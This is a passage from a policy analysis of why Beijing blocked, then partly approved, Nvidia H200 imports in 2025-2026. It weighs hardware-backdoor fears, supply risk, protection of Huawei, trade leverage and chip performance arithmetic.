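There is much less public evidence for a remote switch. Chinese commentators mostly argued that one was possible. One, quoted by Asia Times, said that Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data that could contain a backdoor. He also cited Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, as saying that somebody could plant malicious code during a chip's manufacturing, packaging or testing, and that Chinese buyers would struggle to find it.

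All this is plausible, but it applies to almost any complicated chip that a buyer did not make, and it does not show that the H20 has a backdoor. People's Daily headlined its report on the summons "Nvidia, how can we trust you?", according to All About Industries' *Why business with China is becoming more challenging*, and in Wang and Delach's summary it demanded convincing security proof. Nvidia cannot easily prove that the H20 has no backdoor. It could hand over documents and let Chinese engineers examine its chips, but they could miss a backdoor that was well hidden.

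Buyers can protect themselves to some extent by training their models on a cluster with no internet connection, which would keep remote commands from reaching the chips. That would not stop malicious code set to act on a certain date, and it is less practical for inference, where the chips have to process users' requests as they arrive.

The timing of the summons also made some people suspicious of the regulator's motives. The summons came two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again and days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). The CAC had not summoned Nvidia when lawmakers proposed the tracking bills in May, but the American government was blocking H20 sales to China at that time. The regulator may have waited until the question had practical consequences. It may also have wanted a respectable reason to discourage a chip that competed with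 Huawei's.

### The detour through the United States

Under the terms of the H200 sale, the chips must pass through the United States on their way to China. Reuters reported in May 2026 that this had caused unease in Beijing about possible tampering or hidden vulnerabilities. The story, which Daily Sabah carried as *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*, cited sources who described the detour mainly as a legal workaround.

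Reuters linked the unease to the chips' passage through American territory and did not specifically mention the laboratory tests. Its report appeared four months after the January decisions. Chinese officials presumably noticed the problem as soon as they read the American rule, but no source shows that it influenced the block or the approval.

The chips' detour through the United States adds less risk than it might seem to. Nvidia designs the chip and writes its software, so it could help the American government install a backdoor without bringing the chips there. The detour matters if Nvidia is unwilling to help, because an intelligence agency could try to alter the chips on American soil without the company's knowledge. Nvidia's assurances about its own design would not protect against that.

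### Keeping the chips out of sensitive work

Chinese officials seem to have acted on the security worry when they decided who could use Nvidia's chips. In the weeks before 12 August 2025, they sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

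Bloomberg reported on 8 January 2026, five days before the block, that China expected to approve some H200 imports for commercial use that quarter. The military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises would remain barred because of security concerns. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) includes the Bloomberg report as an update.

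Officials who thought a backdoor unlikely but possible could sensibly admit 400,000 of the chips for China's largest AI companies and still keep them out of ministries, because the harm a backdoor could do depends on where the chip is. If somebody used one to shut down a ByteDance training cluster, the company would lose the use of some very expensive equipment and fall behind its competitors. It would probably keep most of its work, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. The consequences could be far worse if somebody shut down a power grid's control system or copied military files.

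This reply has gaps. Alibaba and Tencent rent computing power to other organisations, so a barred agency might still use H200s through the cloud unless officials also controlled the rentals. All three companies hold personal information about hundreds of millions of people, and the CAC had cited the law protecting such information when it summoned Nvidia. If they used H200s for inference as well as training, a backdoor could expose what people typed into the companies' AI services.

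If Nvidia's chips did have a remote switch, however, the extra danger from the H200 was limited, because most of the exposed computing power was already in Chinese data centres. By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI cards to China in 2025 alone, and 400,000 H200s would add less than a fifth to that.

Chinese companies did not seem very worried about security either. *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* (Ma, 2025), published in the state-run China Daily on 10 December 2025, reported that industry experts expected cybersecurity concerns to hold down demand for the H200. But by the end of that month, companies had asked Nvidia for more than 2 million of the chips. They may have cared less than the government about national security, but they had their own secrets to protect and knew the hardware well.

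Fear of a backdoor does not explain the events of January very well. The block stopped commercial buyers whom officials, applying their own security criteria, had reportedly been preparing to approve a week earlier. The exceptions discussed during the block included joint research with universities, which is not obviously less sensitive than training a chatbot. Officials were also still keeping out the H20 when they approved the H200. The H20 is a pared-down version of the same chip, so fear of a backdoor should have applied to both. Protectionism explains the different treatment much better.

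Security remained part of the official case against American chips. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Beijing had cited fears of a cybersecurity risk, alongside its wish to protect the domestic chip industry. The evidence fits a standing rule that kept Nvidia's chips out of sensitive systems, while other considerations decided how many chips commercial buyers could have.

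### How the H20 came and went in 2025

The case for distrusting American supply is stronger, because Washington had already cut off a chip that Chinese companies were using. Nvidia launched the H20 for the Chinese market in 2023, after the American government banned the sale of its better chips there. In April 2025 the Trump administration required export licences for the H20 too, and apparently granted none. Wang and Delach write that this happened without warning and left companies that had built their AI systems around the chip exposed.

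Nvidia said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. If Nvidia's forecast was about right, Chinese companies missed out on roughly $10 billion worth of chips within a few months.

In May the American government issued guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips. China's Ministry of Commerce later complained that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese chips on the basis of unfounded accusations. Within two months, Chinese companies had lost access to the best chip Nvidia could legally sell them and faced new American pressure over the main alternative.

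In July Washington said it would allow H20 sales again. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the decision as part of an exchange in which China agreed to sell rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States. American chip companies would also have to pay their government 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s and warned customers that demand might exceed supply.

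This time the obstacle was in Beijing. After the CAC summoned Nvidia, officials questioned companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent about why they wanted American chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government was reviewing the security of Nvidia's chips and urging companies to buy Chinese ones in the meantime. When Reuters asked whether China had told companies to avoid the H20, Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said he was not aware of the situation.

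Accounts differ on what Beijing did next. Domino Theory's *Nvidia's H200 is headed to Chinese military firms* says Beijing prohibited companies from buying the H20 in September. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the CAC barred companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance that month from testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Companies had been about to order tens of thousands of them. Both accounts could be true, and by then few Chinese companies could have thought their government wanted them to buy either chip.

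For the companies, both Washington and Beijing were unreliable. The American halt lasted about three months, and the Chinese restrictions that followed were still in place in January 2026.

### What a cut-off would cost

Every H200 sale requires a licence, and the American government could tighten the terms or stop issuing licences whenever its policy changed, so Xiang's argument about supply does not depend on an American plot. According to Wang and Delach, Economic Daily made the same point in December, arguing that a temporary relaxation could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged, and that Chinese companies would still fear interruptions and new scrutiny.

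In early February 2026, soon after China reportedly approved H200 imports, the US State Department pushed for tighter rules on the chip and held up licences for a national security review.

A supply cut would do much less damage than a remote shutdown. If Washington blocked further H200 sales, the chips already in China would keep working. Their owners would have trouble expanding their clusters or replacing failed chips, and might lose Nvidia's technical support. They would also have to adapt their CUDA code to whatever chips they bought next.

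Unreliable supply can therefore give a company good reason to buy more chips quickly, so that it has a stockpile if Washington stops sales. Chinese companies may have reasoned this way when they asked for so many H200s. For them, refusing the chips in January because Washington might block them later would have caused a shortage sooner.

The government also had to consider that companies relying on H200s would get less practice with Huawei's Ascend chips and be less prepared for a cut-off. This would be a separate reason to protect domestic chipmakers. Chinese AI companies would need Huawei as an alternative supplier in an emergency, whether or not it ever became competitive.

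A limited import fits this reasoning well. A company could use about 100,000 H200s for its hardest training jobs, run other work on Chinese chips, and survive the loss of further deliveries. A domestic purchase quota would also help by keeping the company's engineers in practice with Chinese hardware. The limited, conditional approval of 28 January therefore fits fear of a cut-off better than the block two weeks earlier does. The block came just after Washington had made the H200 easier to obtain, and it kept Chinese companies from building up a stock to fall back on.

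Xiang avoided this difficulty by denying that China needed the chips. He said there had been no shortage after China stopped buying the H20 and that some computing centres were underused. Some centres may well have had idle machines, but the big internet companies wanted so many H200s that the centres could not have had enough suitable ones.

### The supply-chain security rules of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Chinese officials gained a firmer legal basis for acting on fears of foreign dependence. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026) announced on 7 April that Premier Li Qiang had signed 18 articles of regulations on the subject. The law firm White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* dates the decree, State Council Order No. 834, to 31 March. The regulations set up a system for monitoring risks to important supply chains and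 let officials investigate and respond to them.

According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), the main triggers for an investigation are discriminatory restrictions by foreign governments, organisations or individuals, and interference with normal trade. Officials can respond by restricting imports or exports, charging special fees or banning transactions. A companion decree, Order No. 835, covers foreign laws that, in China's view, are improperly applied abroad. American export controls are an obvious target for both decrees.

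In its May report, Reuters cited one unnamed source as saying that two recent State Council regulations on supply chain security, almost certainly these, had prompted a government-wide effort to find and eliminate foreign dependencies in critical technology infrastructure. The source said this had increased scrutiny of the H200. The Next Web called the effort a "supply-chain security review" that the State Council was pushing to reduce dependence on American chips. That wording suggests a formal proceeding, which goes further than the Reuters account.

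The decrees appeared two months after the January decisions, so they cannot have caused those decisions, though officials were probably already working on the decrees at the time. They are better evidence about why H200 deliveries were still held up in the spring. Even then, a formal investigation was probably not the obstacle, because the Ministry of Commerce did not issue its procedures for supply chain investigations until 24 June, according to Akin's *China’s Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026). Reuters had reported almost six weeks earlier that no H200s had been delivered.

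## Leverage in talks with Washington

The timing of the block suggests that Chinese officials also wanted leverage in talks with Washington. They stopped H200 imports in the same week that Washington finished approving the chip. Trump was planning to visit Beijing in April 2026, and the two governments' uneasy trade truce was due to expire in November. Concern for Huawei or distrust of American supply would have given Chinese officials a reason to limit imports in any month.

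Two American analysts made this case in a longer version of the Reuters story carried by GDN Online. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group thought Beijing was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get" to dismantle American technology controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said Beijing believed that the United States was "desperate to sell AI chips to China" and that China could therefore demand something in exchange for approving imports. Neither cited a Chinese official. McGuire also opposed the sale, and the claim that Washington looked desperate suited his argument.

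### How refusing to buy can work

Refusing to buy goods gives a buyer leverage only if the seller would lose more from a failed sale than the buyer would, and if the seller believes the buyer will go without them.

Suppose the sale is worth 10 to the United States and the chips are worth 4 to China. If Beijing refuses the chips, Washington is better off also conceding something it values at 6 than losing the sale. If the chips are instead worth 20 to China, Washington can offer nothing and wait for Beijing to give in.

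The value of H200 imports to Beijing depends partly on how much it wants to protect Huawei. The imports add computing power but hurt China's own chipmakers. The more Beijing cares about those chipmakers, the less it loses by refusing the imports, and the more credible its refusal is. Protection and bargaining are therefore largely compatible motives, since a protectionist reason to refuse puts Beijing in a better position to ask for something in return for approval.

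Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued in July 2025 that the Trump administration seemed ready to sell China better chips as Huawei's improved, so that Nvidia would stay competitive there. Under that policy, each advance by Huawei pushes Washington to relax its export limits again, so Beijing gains from supporting Huawei even if its goal is to get better Nvidia chips.

Beijing kept out Nvidia's H20, and about four months later Washington offered the H200, a far better chip. The Americans had their own reasons for the offer, but a Chinese official could easily have concluded that refusing the H20 had led to it, and that refusing the H200 might lead to an offer of a Blackwell chip. This is probably the best argument for the bargaining explanation.

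### What each side stood to gain

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold a total of about 2 million H200s. If 85 per cent of them went to American customers, the 50 per cent cap would let China buy up to 850,000. At $27,000 each, those chips would bring in about $23 billion, of which the US government would take 25 per cent, or $5.7 billion.

Nvidia wanted the business. It had once held roughly 95 per cent of China's market for advanced AI chips, according to Quartz, and Huang said in October 2025 that the company was "100% out of China". Analysts thought the lost sales could cost it as much as $15 billion. The American government, for which $5.7 billion is a small sum, cared more about the aim Sacks had described of taking customers from Huawei.

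China was short of perhaps 1.9 million AI chips or more, so 850,000 H200s would have filled a bit less than half of the gap. Chinese companies, including the largest, had publicly reported requests for over 2 million H200s, more than Nvidia had in stock. This would have made it hard for Beijing to persuade American officials that China could do without them.

Nvidia also had other customers and could use the same factory time to supply them, so a Chinese refusal to buy the H200 could do it only limited harm. Asia Times relays a later Financial Times report that the company moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips, because it did not want to wait on two governments while demand for its best products was strong. Such a move further reduces the harm a refusal can do.

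Washington was divided over the sale, which the bargaining explanation also tends to overlook. Many people there, including McGuire, did not want China to have the H200 at all, and a Chinese refusal gave them what they wanted without their giving anything up. The block put pressure only on Nvidia, Trump and the officials who had backed the sale.

### What Beijing might have wanted

The best-documented Chinese request concerns high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted looser export controls on this memory as part of a trade deal. Free Malaysia Today's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025) attributes the request to Beijing's worry that the controls were holding back Huawei's AI chips.

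Beijing's request that Washington ease export controls on high-bandwidth memory makes sense for a government that wants to be self-sufficient, because more memory would help Huawei make more Ascend chips, while H200s would take customers away from it. The Biden administration had stopped South Korean companies from exporting the memory to China in December 2024. Huawei announced its own version in September 2025, but it was unclear how it could have caught up so fast. However, the request came five months before the block, and no report connects it to the H200.

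Chinese officials also cared about chipmaking equipment, which limits how many chips SMIC can make. In the days before Trump's visit, China's Ministry of Commerce attacked the MATCH Act, an American bill that would tighten controls on such equipment and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to comply, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. The ministry was protesting new restrictions, not offering to buy H200s if Washington lifted the old ones.

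Even if Beijing had made that offer, Nvidia would have had little reason to support it. Rhodium Group expected the administration to keep the equipment controls, and pointed out that Nvidia would want them kept too, because they hold back Huawei. Beijing's refusal gave Huang a strong reason to lobby Washington, but not to ask for looser equipment controls, which would have helped Chinese chipmakers most.

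Beijing may also have wanted better terms for the H200 itself. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that accepting the American revenue share and testing on US soil could make China seem to recognise Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. It also predicts that China would reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. The academics were writing in May and may not have known what officials thought in January.

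There is less evidence that Beijing was holding out for newer Nvidia chips. The reporting on the January block includes no Chinese request for Blackwells, though that explanation is a natural guess after the H20.

### Rare earths for chips

Caixin's *Beijing’s H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025), a commentary published a week after Trump announced the sale, called the offer a diplomatic win for Beijing and the latest step in an exchange of "rare earths for chips". Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, which carmakers, arms manufacturers and many others need. China supplies most of them and had learned in 2025 how much pressure it could apply by withholding them.

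Rhodium Group traces the exchange to April of that year. On 9 April, the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent, his administration told Nvidia that it needed licences to export the H20 to China. China had just added seven rare earths to its list of controlled exports, and it later restricted licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. In July the administration agreed to allow H20 sales again. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that this was a concession in return for magnets. But Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate after talks in London that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

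In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and within weeks it reached a truce with the United States. Under the truce, as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China would suspend the new controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points. For a year from 10 November, it would also suspend a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

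The fact sheet contains no Chinese promise to buy AI chips, so Beijing could refuse them without breaking a written term. That made refusal a fairly safe way to apply pressure, whereas cutting off rare earths again in January would have broken the truce and risked the visit.

Caixin may have been right that trade in chips and rare earths had become linked, but the link does not explain the block very well. Washington made the H200 offer five weeks after the truce, when China had already agreed to suspend its new rare earth controls. If the offer was a concession in return for rare earths, Beijing was refusing that concession when it blocked the chips in mid-January. It might have been holding out for a better one, or it might never have considered the H200 a concession, because it had not asked for it.

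Rare earths also gave Beijing much more leverage over Washington than the H200 did. American factories could not easily replace the metals, whereas a failed H200 sale would mainly hurt one very profitable company.

### Was there a concession in January?

Washington is not known to have conceded anything in the two weeks between the block and the approval of 28 January. If the block was a bargaining move that ended with the approval, Washington should have made a concession in that time.

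*US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a February Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes the US moves that most resemble concessions to Beijing. The Trump administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment in US data centres. It had also put off action against TP-Link's routers, the American internet business of two other Chinese telecoms companies, and Chinese electric trucks and buses.

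These were real benefits for China, but Reuters' sources traced them to the October truce, after which Commerce Department leaders told the staff responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The report dates only one step to January, the removal of the official in charge of those staff, and doesn't give the day. Nothing connects her removal to Nvidia. None of the shelved measures concerned AI chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment.

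Washington did not ease its terms for the H200 itself. It imposed the 25 per cent tariff on 14 January, and in early February the State Department was pushing for tighter rules.

Beijing might have received a private promise that nobody has leaked, or it might have approved the chips as a friendly gesture before the visit, without asking for anything in return. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) took the news as a sign of a "nascent US-China rapprochement". Such a gesture would be almost the opposite of what Goujon and McGuire described.

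A better defence of the leverage explanation is that the approval did not end the pressure. Beijing approved about 400,000 of the 2 million chips its companies had asked for, but it had not settled the conditions, and no sales followed. It could still refuse the rest, or set conditions that the companies could not meet. A small, uncertain approval could also keep Nvidia interested until April. If Nvidia had been sure that China would never buy, it would have had no reason to keep lobbying Washington or to reserve factory capacity for the H200.

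Both the block and the approval could plausibly have been leverage, but an explanation that counts both is very hard to test because it would fit almost anything Beijing did in January. The reversal also gave American officials less reason to believe the next ban, since they had seen a severe-sounding one soften within two weeks.

Some Chinese commentators thought the block was retaliation for the American interception, on 20 December, of a tanker carrying 1.8 million barrels of Venezuelan oil to China. Xia Yuanqi, a Shanghai columnist quoted by Asia Times, valued the cargo at more than a billion dollars and Nvidia's chips at ten times as much. His figure for the oil is far too high, because it implies a price of over $550 a barrel. Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, called Trump's offer a good opportunity for Chinese AI the day before the tanker was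 seized, but five days after the seizure he said that China might not need the H200. However, Bloomberg reported on 8 January, more than two weeks after the seizure, that China expected to approve some imports soon, which makes retaliation a less likely explanation.

### The summit in May

Trump's visit finally took place on 13–15 May. If Beijing had been withholding approval of the H200 to trade it for something, the visit was the obvious time to do so.

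Trump seemed to be preparing for a deal. Huang was not on the original list of business leaders travelling with him, but joined the presidential plane at a stop in Alaska. The Next Web reports that Trump had called him directly.

The leverage yielded very little at the summit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, renewed access for American beef and poultry, and a Chinese promise to address shortages of rare earths. It does not mention AI chips or export controls. The two presidents also created a Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive goods", which almost certainly do not include the H200.

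American officials disagreed about whether chips had come up at the meeting. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Bloomberg that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", and called the decision to allow H200 imports a "sovereign decision" for China. Fudan University recounts that Trump first said the H200 "didn't come up"; he then said it did. In The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026), he says the Chinese had not bought the chips because they "chose not to, they want to develop their own". He added that "something could happen on that".

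The two men may have been talking about different things, because Xi and Trump could have mentioned the H200 without discussing export controls on other technology. But Greer's answer still counts against the bargaining explanation. Goujon thought Beijing wanted to dismantle those controls, and if the Chinese side did not raise them when it met Trump, it wasted four months of pressure. However, lower-level officials may have discussed the controls elsewhere, and Greer had some reason to play down the subject if he had nothing to announce.

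He also did not sound desperate for a sale. Reuters reported during the summit that Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, which The Next Web called a partial commercial concession. But the licences only permitted purchases that Beijing was already holding up, so they gave Beijing nothing new to bargain for.

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* also found little movement on chip controls, despite Huang's presence. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute offers a simpler reason for the stalled purchases. She thinks Beijing moved slowly because its officials disagreed about whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. Outside observers would find it hard to distinguish such indecision from an attempt to get a better offer.

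Rare earths were as contentious as before. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's statements after the summit left out the promise on shortages that the White House had announced. The two sides also did not extend the truce. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, had thought the meeting was mainly meant to reaffirm their pledge to avoid major new restrictions on chips and minerals, and he concluded that they had not done so.

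The two sides extended the truce by only two months when Xi visited Washington in September. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) adds that American officials were still complaining about rare-earth deliveries. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but AI chips and export controls were still in dispute (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had strengthened his position. There is no sign that refusing H200s won Beijing any relief from technology controls, though it may well have bargained skilfully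 in 2026.

### The order of September 2025

When China's internet regulator told companies in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, UnHerd argued that the aim was to gain bargaining power in trade talks rather than to drive Nvidia out. Chinese companies had bought twice as many H20s as Ascend chips in 2024 and had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s early in 2025, so they did not appear to be preparing to do without Nvidia.

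Those purchases show what the companies wanted, but the government gave the order. The RTX Pro 6000D was also a strange chip to use as leverage. Chinese companies already considered it overpriced and underpowered, which made it easy to believe that China would go without it but also meant that Nvidia had less to lose than it would with a popular chip.

That month Beijing also opened anti-dumping and anti-discrimination investigations into American analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage. This looks more like bargaining. Kim, an analyst quoted in Export Compliance Daily (2025), thought the investigations were meant to increase China's leverage in the trade talks. About two months later, China agreed in the truce to end its investigations of American chip companies.

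Beijing gave up the investigations it had started before the negotiation as part of the truce, but it kept the restrictions on Nvidia. The White House's account of the truce includes a general Chinese commitment to end retaliation against American chipmakers but no specific term on buying AI chips, and the H20 was still shut out in January. Beijing therefore probably had reasons besides leverage for the restrictions, even if they also helped to bring about the H200 offer.

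Miller, another analyst at the same discussion, could not tell in September whether Beijing was trying to keep out foreign chips or using a negotiating tactic, and added that "perhaps Xi's not sure either". He thought this uncertainty came partly from broader uncertainty within the Chinese system about how much computing power the country would need and how important AI would become.

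## The need for computing power and the case for rationed imports

On 10 December 2025, two days after Trump announced the H200 sale, officials from the NDRC and MIIT met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many of the chips the companies wanted. The officials promised guidance once they had studied the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. Their request for estimates suggests that they had not already decided to refuse the chip.

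That meeting is a good starting point for the argument that Beijing meant all along to ration H200 imports rather than ban them. On this view, the companies training China's leading AI models would get enough H200s, and everyone else would have to use Chinese chips. Much of the reporting before the approval fits this argument. In December the Financial Times, as quoted by Trivium China (2025), reported that regulators were discussing ways to permit "limited access" to the H200. According to Geopolitechs, people familiar with the discussions said that officials would treat any purchase as a temporary way to ease a shortage of advanced training chips. Even in the week of the customs block, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the government was drafting rules on the total number of chips companies could buy, which would let Nvidia make some sales. Reuters, in a story carried by Business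 Recorder, could not verify the Nikkei report.

Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, thought the January approval showed that Chinese chips still lagged well behind. In MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, she called the purchases "a reality check" for China's AI chip ambitions. She said the country's top AI companies still needed Nvidia to keep pace, despite claims of progress at home. According to MERICS, a few important builders of large models could buy H200s, while smaller companies with lighter needs were drawn towards Chinese suppliers.

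### The Chinese case for buying

Many people in the Chinese industry said they wanted the chip. Zhang Binlei, chief analyst at the consultancy Zhenxin Hui, told Caixin that Chinese internet companies still needed Nvidia's chips to train large models, and that renewed sales would benefit both countries. A representative of a Chinese cloud company called the H200 "undoubtedly the best option" commercially. He said cloud companies had paid a premium even for the H20, and would probably buy Chinese chips while also competing for Nvidia's. Someone at another cloud company said Chinese chips already suited some inference work, but that the country was short of computing power for training. Geopolitechs summarises all three interviews.

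Some nationalists also supported the imports. Xinzhi Observatory, a technology outlet owned by the nationalist news site Guancha, argued in a piece translated by ChinaTalk that China should use H200s to train models now and put the gains into Chinese chips later. It called this "sustaining war through war", an old phrase for an army that lives off captured supplies. By this argument, supporters of self-sufficiency can justify buying American chips as long as the purchases are temporary.

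Chinese state media had also admitted the shortage. Wang and Delach cite a July 2025 People's Daily interview, according to which the Nvidia chip then available to China could not meet the needs of models with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They call that chip the H200, but at that date it can only have been the H20.

### Processing power, memory bandwidth and the kind of work

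American export rules score a chip's processing performance by multiplying the trillions of calculations it does each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The H20 does 148 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 148 × 16, or 2,368. Dividing a chip's calculations per second by its memory bandwidth gives the number of calculations it can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory.

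| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 16-bit calculations per byte fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 37 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 | 235 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | 206 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20 but only 1.2 times its bandwidth, so how much better it is depends on the task.

Suppose a model stores each of its numbers in two bytes. To produce the next word of an answer for one user, the chip fetches each number from memory once and does two calculations with it, a multiplication and an addition, which is one calculation per byte. All three chips can calculate far faster than their memory supplies the numbers, so their speed depends mostly on memory. The H200 is therefore only 1.2 times as fast as the H20, and on paper the H20 is a quarter faster than the 910C. If the chip serves 30 users together, it can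 use each number 30 times per fetch, and the H20 can still calculate as fast as its memory supplies the numbers.

In training, the chip applies each number it fetches to thousands of words of text at once, so the calculations take longer than the fetching. The H200's advantage over the H20 then approaches the full 6.7 times.

This arithmetic simplifies real inference, because a model must process the user's request before it answers, and processing a long document takes a lot of calculation. But it still shows why a government might refuse the H20 and want some H200s. TechNode's *NVIDIA's H200 wins approval but its entry into China remains uncertain* (2025) cites sources who said that Chinese companies wanted the H200 because it outperformed Chinese chips in training.

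Different chips are also harder to combine for training than for inference. In training, each chip processes a share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before the next step, so a slow or faulty chip delays the rest. According to a Chinese business commentary translated by ChinaTalk, it is difficult to train a model on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Inference is easier to divide because each user's question can be processed separately, so a company can send some questions to Ascends and others to Nvidia chips without users noticing.

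According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

Training accounts for less of the demand than inference. According to the same Chinese commentary, 33 per cent of the AI cards in Chinese data centres did training in 2024 and 58 per cent did inference. If a third of the 4 million chips that Wu Zihao thought cloud companies needed were for training, the 400,000 H200s would supply about 30 per cent of those 1.3 million chips by number, and a larger share of the computing power. The ration looks more generous for an individual company. Epoch AI says that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and an even split would have given each of the three buyers about 133,000.

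### Why the H200 was easy to install

Chinese companies could have put H200s to work quickly because they already had code for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200. An analyst at a chip design company, quoted by Geopolitechs, said the H200 would be "essentially plug-and-play" for large technology companies.

For example, a routine that multiplies two large tables of numbers cuts them into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory next to the chip's calculating units. It fetches the next block while the chip works on the current one. The best block size and the best time to fetch each block depend on the chip's design.

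The H200 has the same processing core as the H100, so routines tuned for the H100 suit the H200 too. Its main memory is larger and faster, and existing code can use it without being rewritten. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation, so companies that had bought it in 2024 and 2025 already had suitable tools and engineers who knew them. This would have saved months, which matters if the imports were meant as a stopgap.

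### How many Ascends would replace 400,000 H200s

The size of the January approval is easier to judge in Huawei chips. The answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | 910Cs equal to one H200 | 910Cs equal to 400,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score on paper | 1.32 | 527,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.50 | 600,000 |
| Performance in use | 1.67 | 667,000 |

The last row is based on the DeepSeek researchers' finding that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, and on the assumption that an H200 is no faster than an H100. The H200 has more bandwidth, so 667,000 is probably too low for many jobs. The right percentage also varies with the type of work. If a training run fails on Ascends, as DeepSeek's did, adding more of them may not help.

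In 2025 Huawei told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and it set aside about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects, according to a Bloomberg story carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At that rate, Huawei would have needed its entire 910C output for about two years to match the approved H200s.

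Other counts of Huawei's production in 2025 are much higher, at around 800,000 chips, but they cover the whole Ascend line. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would use up to 1 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and each 910C contains two. The 300,000 910Cs would take 600,000 dies, leaving up to 400,000 for weaker models with one die each. That would make up to 700,000 chips in total, roughly in line with the higher counts.

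Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Even if it had met that target, those chips would have provided less computing power in practice than 400,000 H200s.

McGuire estimates that a much larger sale, of 3 million H200s in 2026, would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. He wanted Washington to stop the sale, but an official in Beijing could use the same estimate to argue for limiting imports. Imports on that scale would have made Chinese chips a minor part of the country's supply while the government was trying to build up its chip industry.

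### Where Chinese chips stood in late 2026

Huawei's newer chips do not close the gap in training. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has 4 terabytes per second, close to the H200. Both do about 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as the H100 and H200, according to Epoch AI. That gives them about 8,000 on the American score, a third less than the 910C.

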